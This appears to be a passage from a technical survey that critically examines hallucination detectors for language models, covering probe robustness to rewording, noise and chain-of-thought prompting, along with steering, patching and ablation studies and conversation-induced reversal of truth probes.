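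A small example shows why training may even favor the wrong feature. Suppose a hidden state contains two yes/no signals. One is a noisy sign that recall has failed, present in 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of sound ones. The other shows that the question mentions a recent year, which is true of 90% of hallucinated answers and 10% of sound ones. The year does not cause errors here, but questions about recent events happen to be harder. If the signals are otherwise independent, logistic regression gives the year about 1.6 times as much weight as the recall signal. The last column shows what happens on new data where half of the questions in each class mention a recent year:

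| What the detector uses | AUROC on the original data | AUROC on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Recall signal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recent year | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both, weighted by logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Anyone choosing between these detectors by their original scores would reject the only one whose score holds up.

Real question sets have the same problem. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) points out that when a test combines easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training, "correct" and "old" become almost the same label. Kazei therefore built a set of 784 questions that also included obscure old facts. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correctness was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used the question's features, including its expected difficulty, and that gain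 was within the variation between test folds.

The result was different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the question-based classifiers by 24.9 points on the PopQA dataset. About 81% of this advantage remained when Kazei applied probes to other datasets without refitting them. A probe trained on outcome labels doesn't necessarily rely on superficial features, but we can't rule this out from its score on the original data.

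Medical questions show how far a score can fall. Vankadaru and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the others. These are the AUROCs for detectors trained on automatically generated questions about research papers:

| Test questions | BioMistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, automatically generated | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| Research papers, labeled by experts | 0.737 | 0.709 |
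| Medical entrance exams | 0.499 | 0.585 |
| Medical licensing exams | 0.474 | 0.593 |

The drops fit the second premise but don't prove that the detectors relied on features unrelated to the cause. Errors on exam questions may have different causes from errors about research papers, and a detector that tracked one real cause perfectly would still miss errors from another. Finding a causal state may also not be enough to make a detector reliable. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports that the detector's output reversed on unfamiliar data in a synthetic task where the researchers had verified a causal site.

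*Mycelium* (2026) classifies hallucination benchmarks by whether their errors arose naturally, were deliberately provoked, or were inserted. Inserted errors allow the most precise labels. For example, the HaluCheck benchmark, described in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), inserts errors into source text and records exactly which words are false. But the editing procedure caused these errors. The hidden states of a model reading the altered text may reflect them but did not produce them.

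Studies that change activations also use outcome labels. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) adds vectors to a model's hidden states during generation, but takes its hallucination labels entirely from the datasets' annotations, such as reference answers.

A detector can score high on one dataset whether or not it tracks the causes of hallucinations.

### The barometer objection

Detectors are meant to predict hallucinations, so it may seem unreasonable to require them to track a cause. A barometer is useful for predicting storms even though it doesn't cause them, and moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

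A detector can be judged without causal labels, by its accuracy on new examples, as long as a company uses it on the same model and with the same kinds of questions and prompts as in testing. In that setting, causal labels would add an explanation but might not make the detector's predictions more accurate.

A barometer can mislead when the link between its reading and the weather changes. Air pressure falls by about 12 hectopascals for every 100 metres of height near sea level, so a barometer carried up a hill can give a reading that would signal bad weather at the bottom. Users can correct for this because they know that the barometer measures air pressure and how height affects it. With most probes, nobody knows which property of the text or the model produces the score, so nobody can predict which changes will make the probe unreliable.

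A barometer can predict the weather without affecting it, as long as its readings track the weather reliably. Similarly, a detector could use a feature that reliably accompanies the cause of a hallucination, even if the model never uses that feature. Researchers can look for such a feature by testing under many conditions, but those tests only cover the changes they thought to include.

### Why interventions don't supply the labels

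If the labels are missing, researchers might try to produce them by intervening on each error. All the usual methods run into problems.

Patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another, works best with two prompts that differ in a single respect. Factual recall provides such pairs. For example, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about location changes the answer from Paris to Rome, and researchers can look for the states responsible for the change.

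A hallucination has no obvious matched run to compare it with. Changing the subject of the question also changes the correct answer, and rewording the question shifts the tokens, so the two runs' hidden states no longer line up. Sampling a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because the two runs have identical hidden states until the first word that differs, and only the random choice of that word separates them.

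A different problem with ablation is that other components may compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete and noisy compensation after single heads were removed, in several models and on ordinary text. This compensation makes it unclear whether the responsible component is the one that was originally active or the one that took over.

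Some of this compensation may be an illusion. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that components which seem to compensate for an ablation often oppose the removed component in the intact model. For example, suppose one head adds 10 to the score for "Apple" and a later component responds by subtracting 4. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6. A researcher who expected a drop of 10 might conclude that a backup component had added 4 points, when the later component had only stopped subtracting them.

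A hallucination may not have a single component as its cause. Kadem and Zheng note that a common test of explanations assumes that removing a component has the same effect whether or not others are present. When that assumption fails, importance can only be assigned to a combination of components. The hallucination signal may also be in several places at once. Vankadaru and colleagues picked the 50 neurons that best predicted errors at each of two token positions. At most about three neurons appeared in both lists, even though the overall patterns of activation were similar.

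Steering has the opposite problem, because it can change the output without acting on the original cause. Kazei tried to turn Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers into refusals by adding a vector to the hidden state of the last prompt token in a late layer. When the vector was slightly smaller than the hidden state, 97% of 30 wrong answers began with typical refusal words, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model still answered the question.

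Two other vectors, found by different methods, had almost the same effect, although the three were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Forcing the model to begin with the refusal words, without changing any hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The vectors therefore seem to work by changing the first word. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers intact, so the push affected whether the model attempted an answer much more than whether it could answer correctly.

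Steering a model along a direction that is almost perfect for detection can even increase hallucinations. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along the difference between their average hidden states made the model invent more answers. Steering along another vector, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, though each separated the groups almost perfectly. Near-perfect separation therefore did not identify a unique direction or show which one the model uses.

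The same study found one behavior that a single vector could both detect and control: whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. Adding the vector removed the formatting in every test, while 100 random vectors had no effect. Such control is therefore possible for formatting, which the model can always add or leave out, but a correct answer requires a particular fact.

Random vectors are an essential control in steering experiments because any large enough change to a model's activations will alter some answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of errors in step-by-step reasoning, found that steering along a direction that predicted the model's behavior did no better than steering along random directions across 11,556 generated texts.

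### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied probing, steering, patching and component interventions to the same kind of hallucination. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose an action from a list of those available on the page. They counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list.

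In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax's website. It tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". Across 300 tasks, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. The researchers then turned probe weights into steering vectors and added them at different points in the text. They also tried strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward blocks, following the approach of Sun and colleagues' AARF. The best results were:

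| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering where the model starts to identify the page element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same vector with a different list format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the first token of the element's identifier | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Tripling one layer's attention heads and halving three feed-forward blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% |

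If the rates in the second row applied to all of the agent's actions, hallucinations would fall from 326 to about 95 per 1,000. But judging by the percentages, the test included only about 41 hallucinated actions, of which steering fixed 35. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%. This result also came from the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. Doubling the strength fixed nothing and broke 96.9% of valid actions. An action also counted as fixed if it was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

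The 85.4% and 8.9% figures are not quite comparable, because the component interventions acted at the first token of the identifier. Steering fixed only 46.3% at that position, which is still much better than the component interventions did. No small set of components seems to account for the errors, although the right combination might not have been among the dozens the researchers tried.

Damaging single components produced errors unlike the model's natural hallucinations. Amplifying one feed-forward block tenfold made the model write strings such as "VA R-1000000000", while the names it hallucinated on its own were plausible, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Showing that a component can cause some error therefore does not show that it caused the errors under study.

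Patching suggested that the list of actions influenced the model's output. When the model had wrongly written "Search", adding noise to the list's representation lowered the probability of that word to 0.325, compared with 0.672 when the researchers added noise to the task description. Restoring the original top-layer state raised the probability by 0.36, an almost full recovery. This recovery is weak evidence of where the error began, because the top-layer state at the output position determines the next word regardless of what happened earlier.

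The source of the model's choice also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element earlier in the task, so it could still take the element's name from its record of past actions when noise corrupted the list. A causal label that was right for one step would therefore be wrong for another, even with the same output.

To make matched pairs, Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action that the model had chosen and ran the step again. The model then hallucinated in only 38% of cases. After one more step, the model's actions in the original and altered runs matched only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages, so their hidden states were no longer comparable.

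Changing the list from JSON to numbered lines reduced the success of steering from 85.4% to 58.1%, even though the selectable elements were the same. Judging by the percentages, the second test probably had about 31 hallucinated actions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The probe's AUROC also fell. The vector's effect evidently depends partly on the format, but it still fixed more than half of the errors, which suggests that it also affects something the two formats share. Aghzal and colleagues do not report comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

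### No corrections in seven models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative result in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. The probes' best AUROCs ranged from 0.583 to 0.726. They then steered each model along the difference between the average states of right and wrong answers, with six strengths and in both directions. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations.

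The researchers suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the intervention may have been too limited. The intervention changed one layer at one position, just before the answer. A second test at the top layer had the same result. Steering at several positions or layers might work better, but the researchers did not try it.

The web agent is also easier to correct because its valid options are all in the prompt and any of them counts as a fix, whereas a trivia question has one right answer that the model has to recall. Missing knowledge may not explain every failure, though, because a model sometimes answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

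A rate of exactly zero is surprising because large random changes usually turn a few wrong answers into right ones, and so does randomness in the choice of words. Yet Roy and colleagues report that the rate stayed at zero when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. They don't report how many answers changed at all, or what effect random vectors had. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the intervention was strong but applied to the wrong state, or barely affected the model.

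The paper also gives inconsistent detection results. It reports that a score based on output probabilities beat the probes by 0.157 on Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 on Qwen2.5-7B, but the differences in its table are 0.101 and 0.081. The score beats the probes with either set of figures.

The two studies tested different errors and defined success differently, so together they don't show that steering works on hallucinations in general or that it never does. Aghzal and colleagues fixed at most 41.5% of hallucinated actions when they steered at the end of the prompt, which is the closest match to Roy and colleagues' method.

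### A detector that estimates causes from its own loss

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, tried to build causal reasoning into the detector. CausalGaze represents an answer as a network in which each token's hidden state is a point and each attention weight is a connection. It then estimates how much each connection matters:

$$S = \left|\,A \odot \nabla_A L\,\right|$$

Here *A* is the table of attention weights, *L* is the detector's error on the label, and the gradient ∇ measures how much that error would change if a weight changed slightly. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A connection with weight 0.4 and gradient 0.5 scores 0.2, while one with weight 0.6 and gradient 0 scores 0. A small network uses the scores to strengthen or weaken connections before a classifier labels the answer.

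This intervention, which Kong and colleagues call counterfactual, changes only the detector's input. The language model has already written its answer and is not rerun with the altered attention. A high score therefore shows that a connection affects the detector's decision, but not whether it affected the answer. The gradient also comes from outcome labels, so it can favor the same correlated features as any other training signal. Finally, the formula requires the true label, which nobody has for a new answer, and the method's description does not specify a substitute.

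The gains over HaluGNN, an earlier detector that uses the same kind of network without this step, were small on TruthfulQA:

| Model | HaluGNN | CausalGaze | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.8803 | 0.8805 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.8392 | 0.8680 | 0.0288 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8647 | 0.8851 | 0.0204 |

The gradient scores seem to help classification. Replacing them with random numbers lowered F1 by an average of 0.047 across three models and four datasets, with the largest losses on HaluEval. CausalGaze's F1 on unfamiliar datasets was also 3.6% higher on average than HaluGNN's, as expected if CausalGaze relied less on features specific to one dataset. But simpler inputs or stronger regularisation can improve transfer too, not only causal information. A direct test would remove the high-scoring connections inside the language model, rerun the model, and compare the effect with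 that of removing random connections of similar weight.

### Benchmarks with known mechanisms

Another way to get causal labels is to train a model with a known mechanism. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components, and prevented all other components from affecting the output. Because they knew the true circuit, they could check whether circuit-finding methods found it. The benchmark doesn't cover hallucination, but researchers could extend the approach to it.

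Work on hallucination has controlled causes outside the model's computation, such as its training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) taught a model some invented facts, kept others unknown, and then trained it on questions about both. Comparing models trained with and without the unknown facts shows how many extra errors training on unknown facts causes. The comparison can't show which individual errors would have happened anyway, or which hidden states produced them.

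*HalluWorld* (2026) places the model in controlled, artificial environments whose true state is known, so it can sort errors into failures of perception, memory, causal reasoning and uncertainty. These categories are more informative than a single "wrong" label, but they still describe the model's behavior. The paper suggests tracing the model's internal states as future work.

A benchmark for detectors could combine these approaches. Researchers would build a model with a known fault that produces false answers, and add a harmless feature that accompanies the fault in the training data but not in the test data. A detector's score would drop on the test data if it relied on the harmless feature rather than the fault, as in the example of the recent year. Adding a second fault that produces the same false answers would show whether a detector can tell the two causes apart.

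A detector that succeeded on such a model would still need testing on natural errors. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from transformers built to follow a known program may not apply to naturally trained ones. An artificial model can keep its fault in one place, while the web-agent results suggest that natural errors can involve many components and use information from different parts of the prompt. If a detector failed on the artificial model, though, it would be hard to trust as a guide to causes elsewhere.

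## Rewording, noise and context

Rewording the input can lower a detector's AUROC even though the model and the facts stay the same. There are three possible reasons. The detector may misclassify hidden states that still contain the signal. The hidden states may separate true text from false text less clearly, so a new detector also fails. Or the model may answer the new wording differently, which changes the correct label.

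### Telling the three failures apart

Researchers can separate these cases by retraining the probe on the reworded text and grading the model's answers again:

| Failure | Original probe | Retrained probe | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread signal | does badly | does well | unchanged |
| Weaker separation | does badly | does badly | unchanged |
| Changed answer | seems to do badly if researchers reuse old labels | can seem to do badly for the same reason | changed |

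A probe can fail on negated sentences even when the activations still separate true statements from false ones. SAPLMA fell to chance on Levinstein and Herrmann's negated sentences, but probes retrained on negated sentences do as well on them as probes do on the originals. Translation can weaken the separation. When researchers translated simple English statements into French and Spanish, even probes retrained on the translations did worse.

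Rewording a prompt can change the model's answer. For example, a model might complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony" but answer "Apple" when the user asks which company owns Beats Music. A detector should give the second answer a lower hallucination score because it is correct. Such changes are common enough that researchers search for them automatically. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer wrongly. The trained model exposed more failures than 7- and 32-billion-parameter paraphrasing models that were not trained for this task.

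Reusing old labels after rewording can make a good detector look poor. Suppose 20% of the answers labeled hallucinated are now correct, and 10% of those labeled sound are now wrong. By the formula for label errors given earlier, a perfect detector would score only 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. Tests that use prewritten statements avoid this problem because the model doesn't write anything.

### Retraining probes on altered text

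Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used finished statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* to test whether the separation itself weakens. They studied ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset was Azaria and Mitchell's simple true and false sentences. For the other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), they joined each question to a right or wrong answer. They then altered the text in five ways:

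- Typos changed between one and five characters at random positions.
- Punctuation noise added a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Negation reversed each statement's meaning, and therefore its label.
- "Yoda speak" changed the word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Machine translation turned the text into French or Spanish.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested new probes on each altered version, using either SAPLMA's small network or a linear classifier. They also tried P(True), which shows the model six worked examples, asks whether a statement is correct, and uses the probability of the reply as the score. The retrained probes measure how much information remains in the hidden states, but the researchers chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. Another layer might have kept true and false statements better separated.

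They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here *u* is the sequence of tokens in a statement and *N* is the number of tokens. Text that the model predicts poorly has a high perplexity. To check this measure, the researchers used OLMo, whose training data is public. Across versions of the simple statements, perplexity was higher when the text's six-token sequences were rarer in the training data (correlation −0.69).

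On the original simple statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. The scores fell as perplexity rose. Across all four datasets, the network's AUROC also fell, from starting values between 0.75 and 0.98. Typos, punctuation noise and changed word order all fitted this pattern. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered AUROC more than its perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the decline.

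Negation had no effect on perplexity or on the retrained probes, although it lowered P(True). Haller and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are robust to negation, but their test can't establish this. A probe trained only on negated sentences can succeed by detecting whether the sentence names a matching pair, such as Paris and France, and reversing its answer. This would work even if the model ignored the word "not". A stricter test would mix negated and plain sentences in the same training set.

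The decline was similar on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but the slope against perplexity was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. However, the researchers picked the questions by the model's answers to the original wording, and the model may have answered some of the altered versions wrongly. The result therefore doesn't show that the separation weakens while the answers stay correct.

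### What the slopes can show

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a "standardized slope" of AUROC against perplexity. These are some of the slopes for the small network:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
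| OLMo-7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |

The paper does not state the scale of its slopes, but percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity would be plausible. A slope of −5.30 means the researchers did not standardise both variables, because in a regression with one predictor, doing so would make the slope equal to their correlation, which cannot be below −1. The slopes also cannot be changes in AUROC on a 0-to-1 scale per unit of perplexity, because a slope of −0.43 would take a detector from 0.96 to 0.53 after a single unit.

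If that is the scale, comparing slopes between models can mislead. A loss of 10 points gives a slope of −2 when perplexity rises by 5, but only −0.5 when it rises by 20. Larger models usually predict text better, so the same alterations may raise their perplexity by fewer units and produce a steeper slope for the same loss. This could explain some of the steep slopes for Llama-3.1-70B, which Haller and colleagues describe as the least robust model.

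The smallest Llama model started at an AUROC of only 0.59, so it had little room to fall before reaching chance (0.5). Yet its slope on simple statements is steeper than that of the 8-billion-parameter model, which started at 0.96. The slopes are therefore good evidence that AUROC falls in most of the models, but weak evidence about which model's AUROC falls most.

The Gemma models don't fit the claim that every model degrades, because their slopes are mostly close to zero, and slightly positive on MMLU. This could mean that their separation is stable, that it was weak to begin with, or that their perplexities covered a very wide range.

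Text length complicates the comparison between subjects. Haller and colleagues found that history questions lost more than sociology questions and were surprised that familiar subjects weren't more robust. But the five MMLU subjects with the steepest slopes (three history subjects, law and medicine) also have the longest texts. Longer passages receive more stray punctuation, and a probe that reads only the last token depends on the model carrying information across a longer stretch of damaged text.

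Haller and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that models' knowledge is brittle. Some of the loss may instead come from damage to the input, since a typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement. They also acknowledge that users rarely write text with punctuation noise.

### Fluent paraphrases

Probes were much more stable in an earlier test with ordinary rewording. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) studied eight Falcon, Mistral and Mixtral models. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as Victor Hugo's birth in France, and made false versions by replacing one item with another of the same type, such as France with China. As the probe, they trained a small network on the 24th layer's hidden states for about 54,000 of these statements.

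Another language model then wrote ten paraphrases of each test statement. After the researchers removed duplicates and paraphrases with a different meaning, an average of eight per statement remained. Without retraining, the probes' overall scores (area under the precision-recall curve, not AUROC) varied by at most about 3 percentage points across paraphrases. The probes also partly generalized to French and Polish translations.

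Scores for individual facts were less stable, which can happen even when the overall result is steady. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 for truth, and all the false ones score below 0.5. If rewording swaps the two true statements' scores, each changes by 0.3, but both statements still rank above all the false ones. A user who relies on the score for one answer could therefore see a large change that doesn't appear in the overall result.

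Mahaut and colleagues' results probably differ from Haller and colleagues' because of the type of rewording. A paraphrase written by a language model is fluent and uses common phrasing, so it should resemble the tested model's training text more than a statement with stray punctuation or scrambled word order does. Mahaut and colleagues also had far more training statements than Azaria and Mitchell's dataset provides.

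A change in format does not always cause a large loss either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes truth probes fitted on plain text and applied to statements inside a chat template, the formatting that marks which words are the user's and which are the model's. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes used in their training format. But the web agent's probe lost accuracy when researchers changed the format of the agent's list of actions.

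### A paraphrase test on fine-tuned models

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers, and trained a probe to distinguish their hidden states. The probe's score fell from above 0.999 to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were paraphrased. This does not necessarily contradict the stable results, because the probe was not trained to detect natural hallucinations.

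Fine-tuning itself changes a model's activations in ways a probe can detect. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of a model on random data with no difference in truthfulness, and a probe still told them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Before any fine-tuning, probes separated hidden states for right and wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84. Much of the near-perfect score may therefore come from detecting which copy produced the activations.

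Zolfaghari argues that the mark and the "honesty" signal are largely separate, because the directions found in the two experiments had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But each pair of copies could have its own mark, pointing in a different direction. If so, the low similarity would not show that the first pair's direction is free of such a mark.

The paraphrase test had 106 questions at each of three levels:

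| Model | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

Gemma-2-2B, which Zolfaghari trained three times, scored between 0.550 and 0.571. If each test had 106 examples of both classes, a probe with no information would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58, so most of these results are indistinguishable from chance.

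It is odd that replacing a few words hurt the probe's performance as much as translating the whole question and back, and that the same kind of probe scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU, whose questions are entirely different. A limitation that Zolfaghari mentions could explain both. The original computing environment was lost, and the copies in the paraphrase test may have used different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment. If so, the probe may have failed because the copies had changed.

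Testing the original questions on the copies used for the paraphrases would settle the matter. Zolfaghari instead compares the paraphrase scores with the near-perfect scores from the main experiment. The result supports including paraphrases in any evaluation, but it doesn't show that rewording reduces an ordinary hallucination detector to chance.

### Noise added to activations

Zolfaghari also added random noise directly to the activations, which tests a probe's margin for error without changing the text. The effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between the classes. Suppose a probe's scores have a bell-shaped distribution in each class, with averages *d* apart and a standard deviation of *s*. If noise adds a standard deviation of *σ* to every score, then

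$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* = 4 and *s* = 1, AUROC is 0.998 without noise and 0.897 with *σ* = 2. In a layer where every activation is ten times as large, the same noise lowers AUROC only to 0.997. A layer can therefore look robust just because its numbers are large.

Zolfaghari first added noise only to the activations of the copy trained on wrong answers. At *σ* = 2, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.61 in the early layers and 1.00 in the late ones, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 1.00 throughout. Zolfaghari then added noise to both classes and found that the ratio of the class gap to the noise helped predict a layer's AUROC. At *σ* = 0.1, layers with a ratio above about 16 kept an AUROC above 0.96, while those with a ratio below 4 were generally under 0.80. In Llama's first layer, the gap was about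 half the size of the noise.

Independent random noise is only a rough model of real disturbances. Quantisation, for example, can shift many activations together, and a typo affects activations across layers because the model computes them from the misspelled word.

Adding noise while the model writes can also help detection. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), researchers added random values between 0 and 0.07 to feed-forward activations in layers 20 to 32. The model generated ten answers to each question, and the detector measured how much they varied. The idea is that a small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the model has little information to support it. Adding noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. The tests with and without noise both used a sampling temperature of 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether a higher temperature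 would have helped as much.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Many users ask a model to reason before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This changes the activations and often the answer. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested three such prompts on four models and four datasets, using eight detectors, none of which was a trained probe. They graded answers both by word overlap and by similarity of meaning.

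The researchers report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. Their tables contain only 726 settings, because one detector is missing for some models and datasets, which would make the share 61%. The number of falls does not show how large they were. The last column of this table gives the average change on three question-answering datasets when the prompt asked the model to think step by step, calculated from the published scores:

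| Detector | Settings where AUROC fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its certainty | 42 of 54 | −0.044 |
| Model checks its answer against samples | 68 of 96 | −0.035 |
| Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 | −0.024 |
| Sharpness of activations | 68 of 96 | −0.003 |
| Perplexity | 64 of 96 | −0.002 |
| EigenScore | 48 of 96 | 0.000 |
| LLM-Check, hidden states | 53 of 96 | +0.004 |
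| LLM-Check, attention | 41 of 96 | +0.012 |

Performance fell most clearly for methods that ask the model to assess itself. For example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film both with and without reasoning, but its stated certainty could rise from 0.2 to 1.0 when its reasoning cited "reliable sources". Cheng and colleagues also describe methods based on internal states as less robust, but the hidden-state and attention scores did not fall on average in these tests.

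The averages hide large changes in both directions. On HaluEval, the attention score fell from 0.728 to 0.506 for a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, with answers graded by meaning. For Llama-3.1-70B, with answers graded by word overlap, it rose from 0.572 to 0.701. This is the closest available test of an attention-based score under changed prompts, but it doesn't cover trained attention detectors such as Lookback Lens. The ratio Lookback Lens uses depends on the length of the text generated so far, so it could change when the model writes out its reasoning.

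The published scores may also leave out cases where a detector ranks answers in the wrong order. None of the hundreds of AUROCs in the tables is below 0.5, although many are between 0.50 and 0.52. With so many this close to chance, some should have fallen slightly below it. The researchers may have reversed the ones that did. If so, a score that fell from 0.55 to 0.45 would still be reported as 0.55, but a user with a fixed detector would get misleading warnings.

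Part of the measured loss occurs because the answers change. In a separate multiple-choice test, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 80.8% to 91.6%, while the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.800 to 0.761. The remaining errors were probably harder to detect than the ones reasoning had corrected. If half of a model's errors are easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.90, and half are hard, with an AUROC of 0.60, the overall AUROC is 0.75. If reasoning then corrects all the easy errors, the AUROC falls to about 0.60, even if no remaining error has become harder to detect.

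This cannot be the full explanation, because Cheng and colleagues found that models also assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers after reasoning. Comparing scores with and without reasoning on questions that a model answers wrongly both ways would help separate the two effects.

### When a conversation reverses the scores

Long conversations can cause a more serious failure, in which a probe ranks false statements above true ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions on Gemma-3-27B's hidden states for yes/no questions. They supplied both answers to every question and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No", so the labels did not depend on what the model would have said.

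They summarised the results with a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

Here *φ* is the probe's score for factuality, before conversion to a probability, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. The margin reflects such a reversal but not a shift that both answers share. If every score fell by 4, the margin would stay the same, while a detector with a fixed threshold might start flagging every answer.

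The researchers first tried a short prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with deliberately false answers. The probe had separated factual and false answers cleanly, but after this prompt the margin became negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes on Qwen3-14B.

As in Jayabahu's game, the probe may have learned the prescribed answer instead of the factual one. To reduce this problem, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training set and fitted a new probe. They then replayed two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it made claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative.

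The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model answered every question on that topic wrongly, and the probe tended to score those answers as factual. This is a serious problem for users, because the detector fails when the model is most likely to be wrong. The probe's scores were still informative, since a reversed ranking contains as much information as a correct one, but using them would require a way to detect that the conversation had reversed the ranking.

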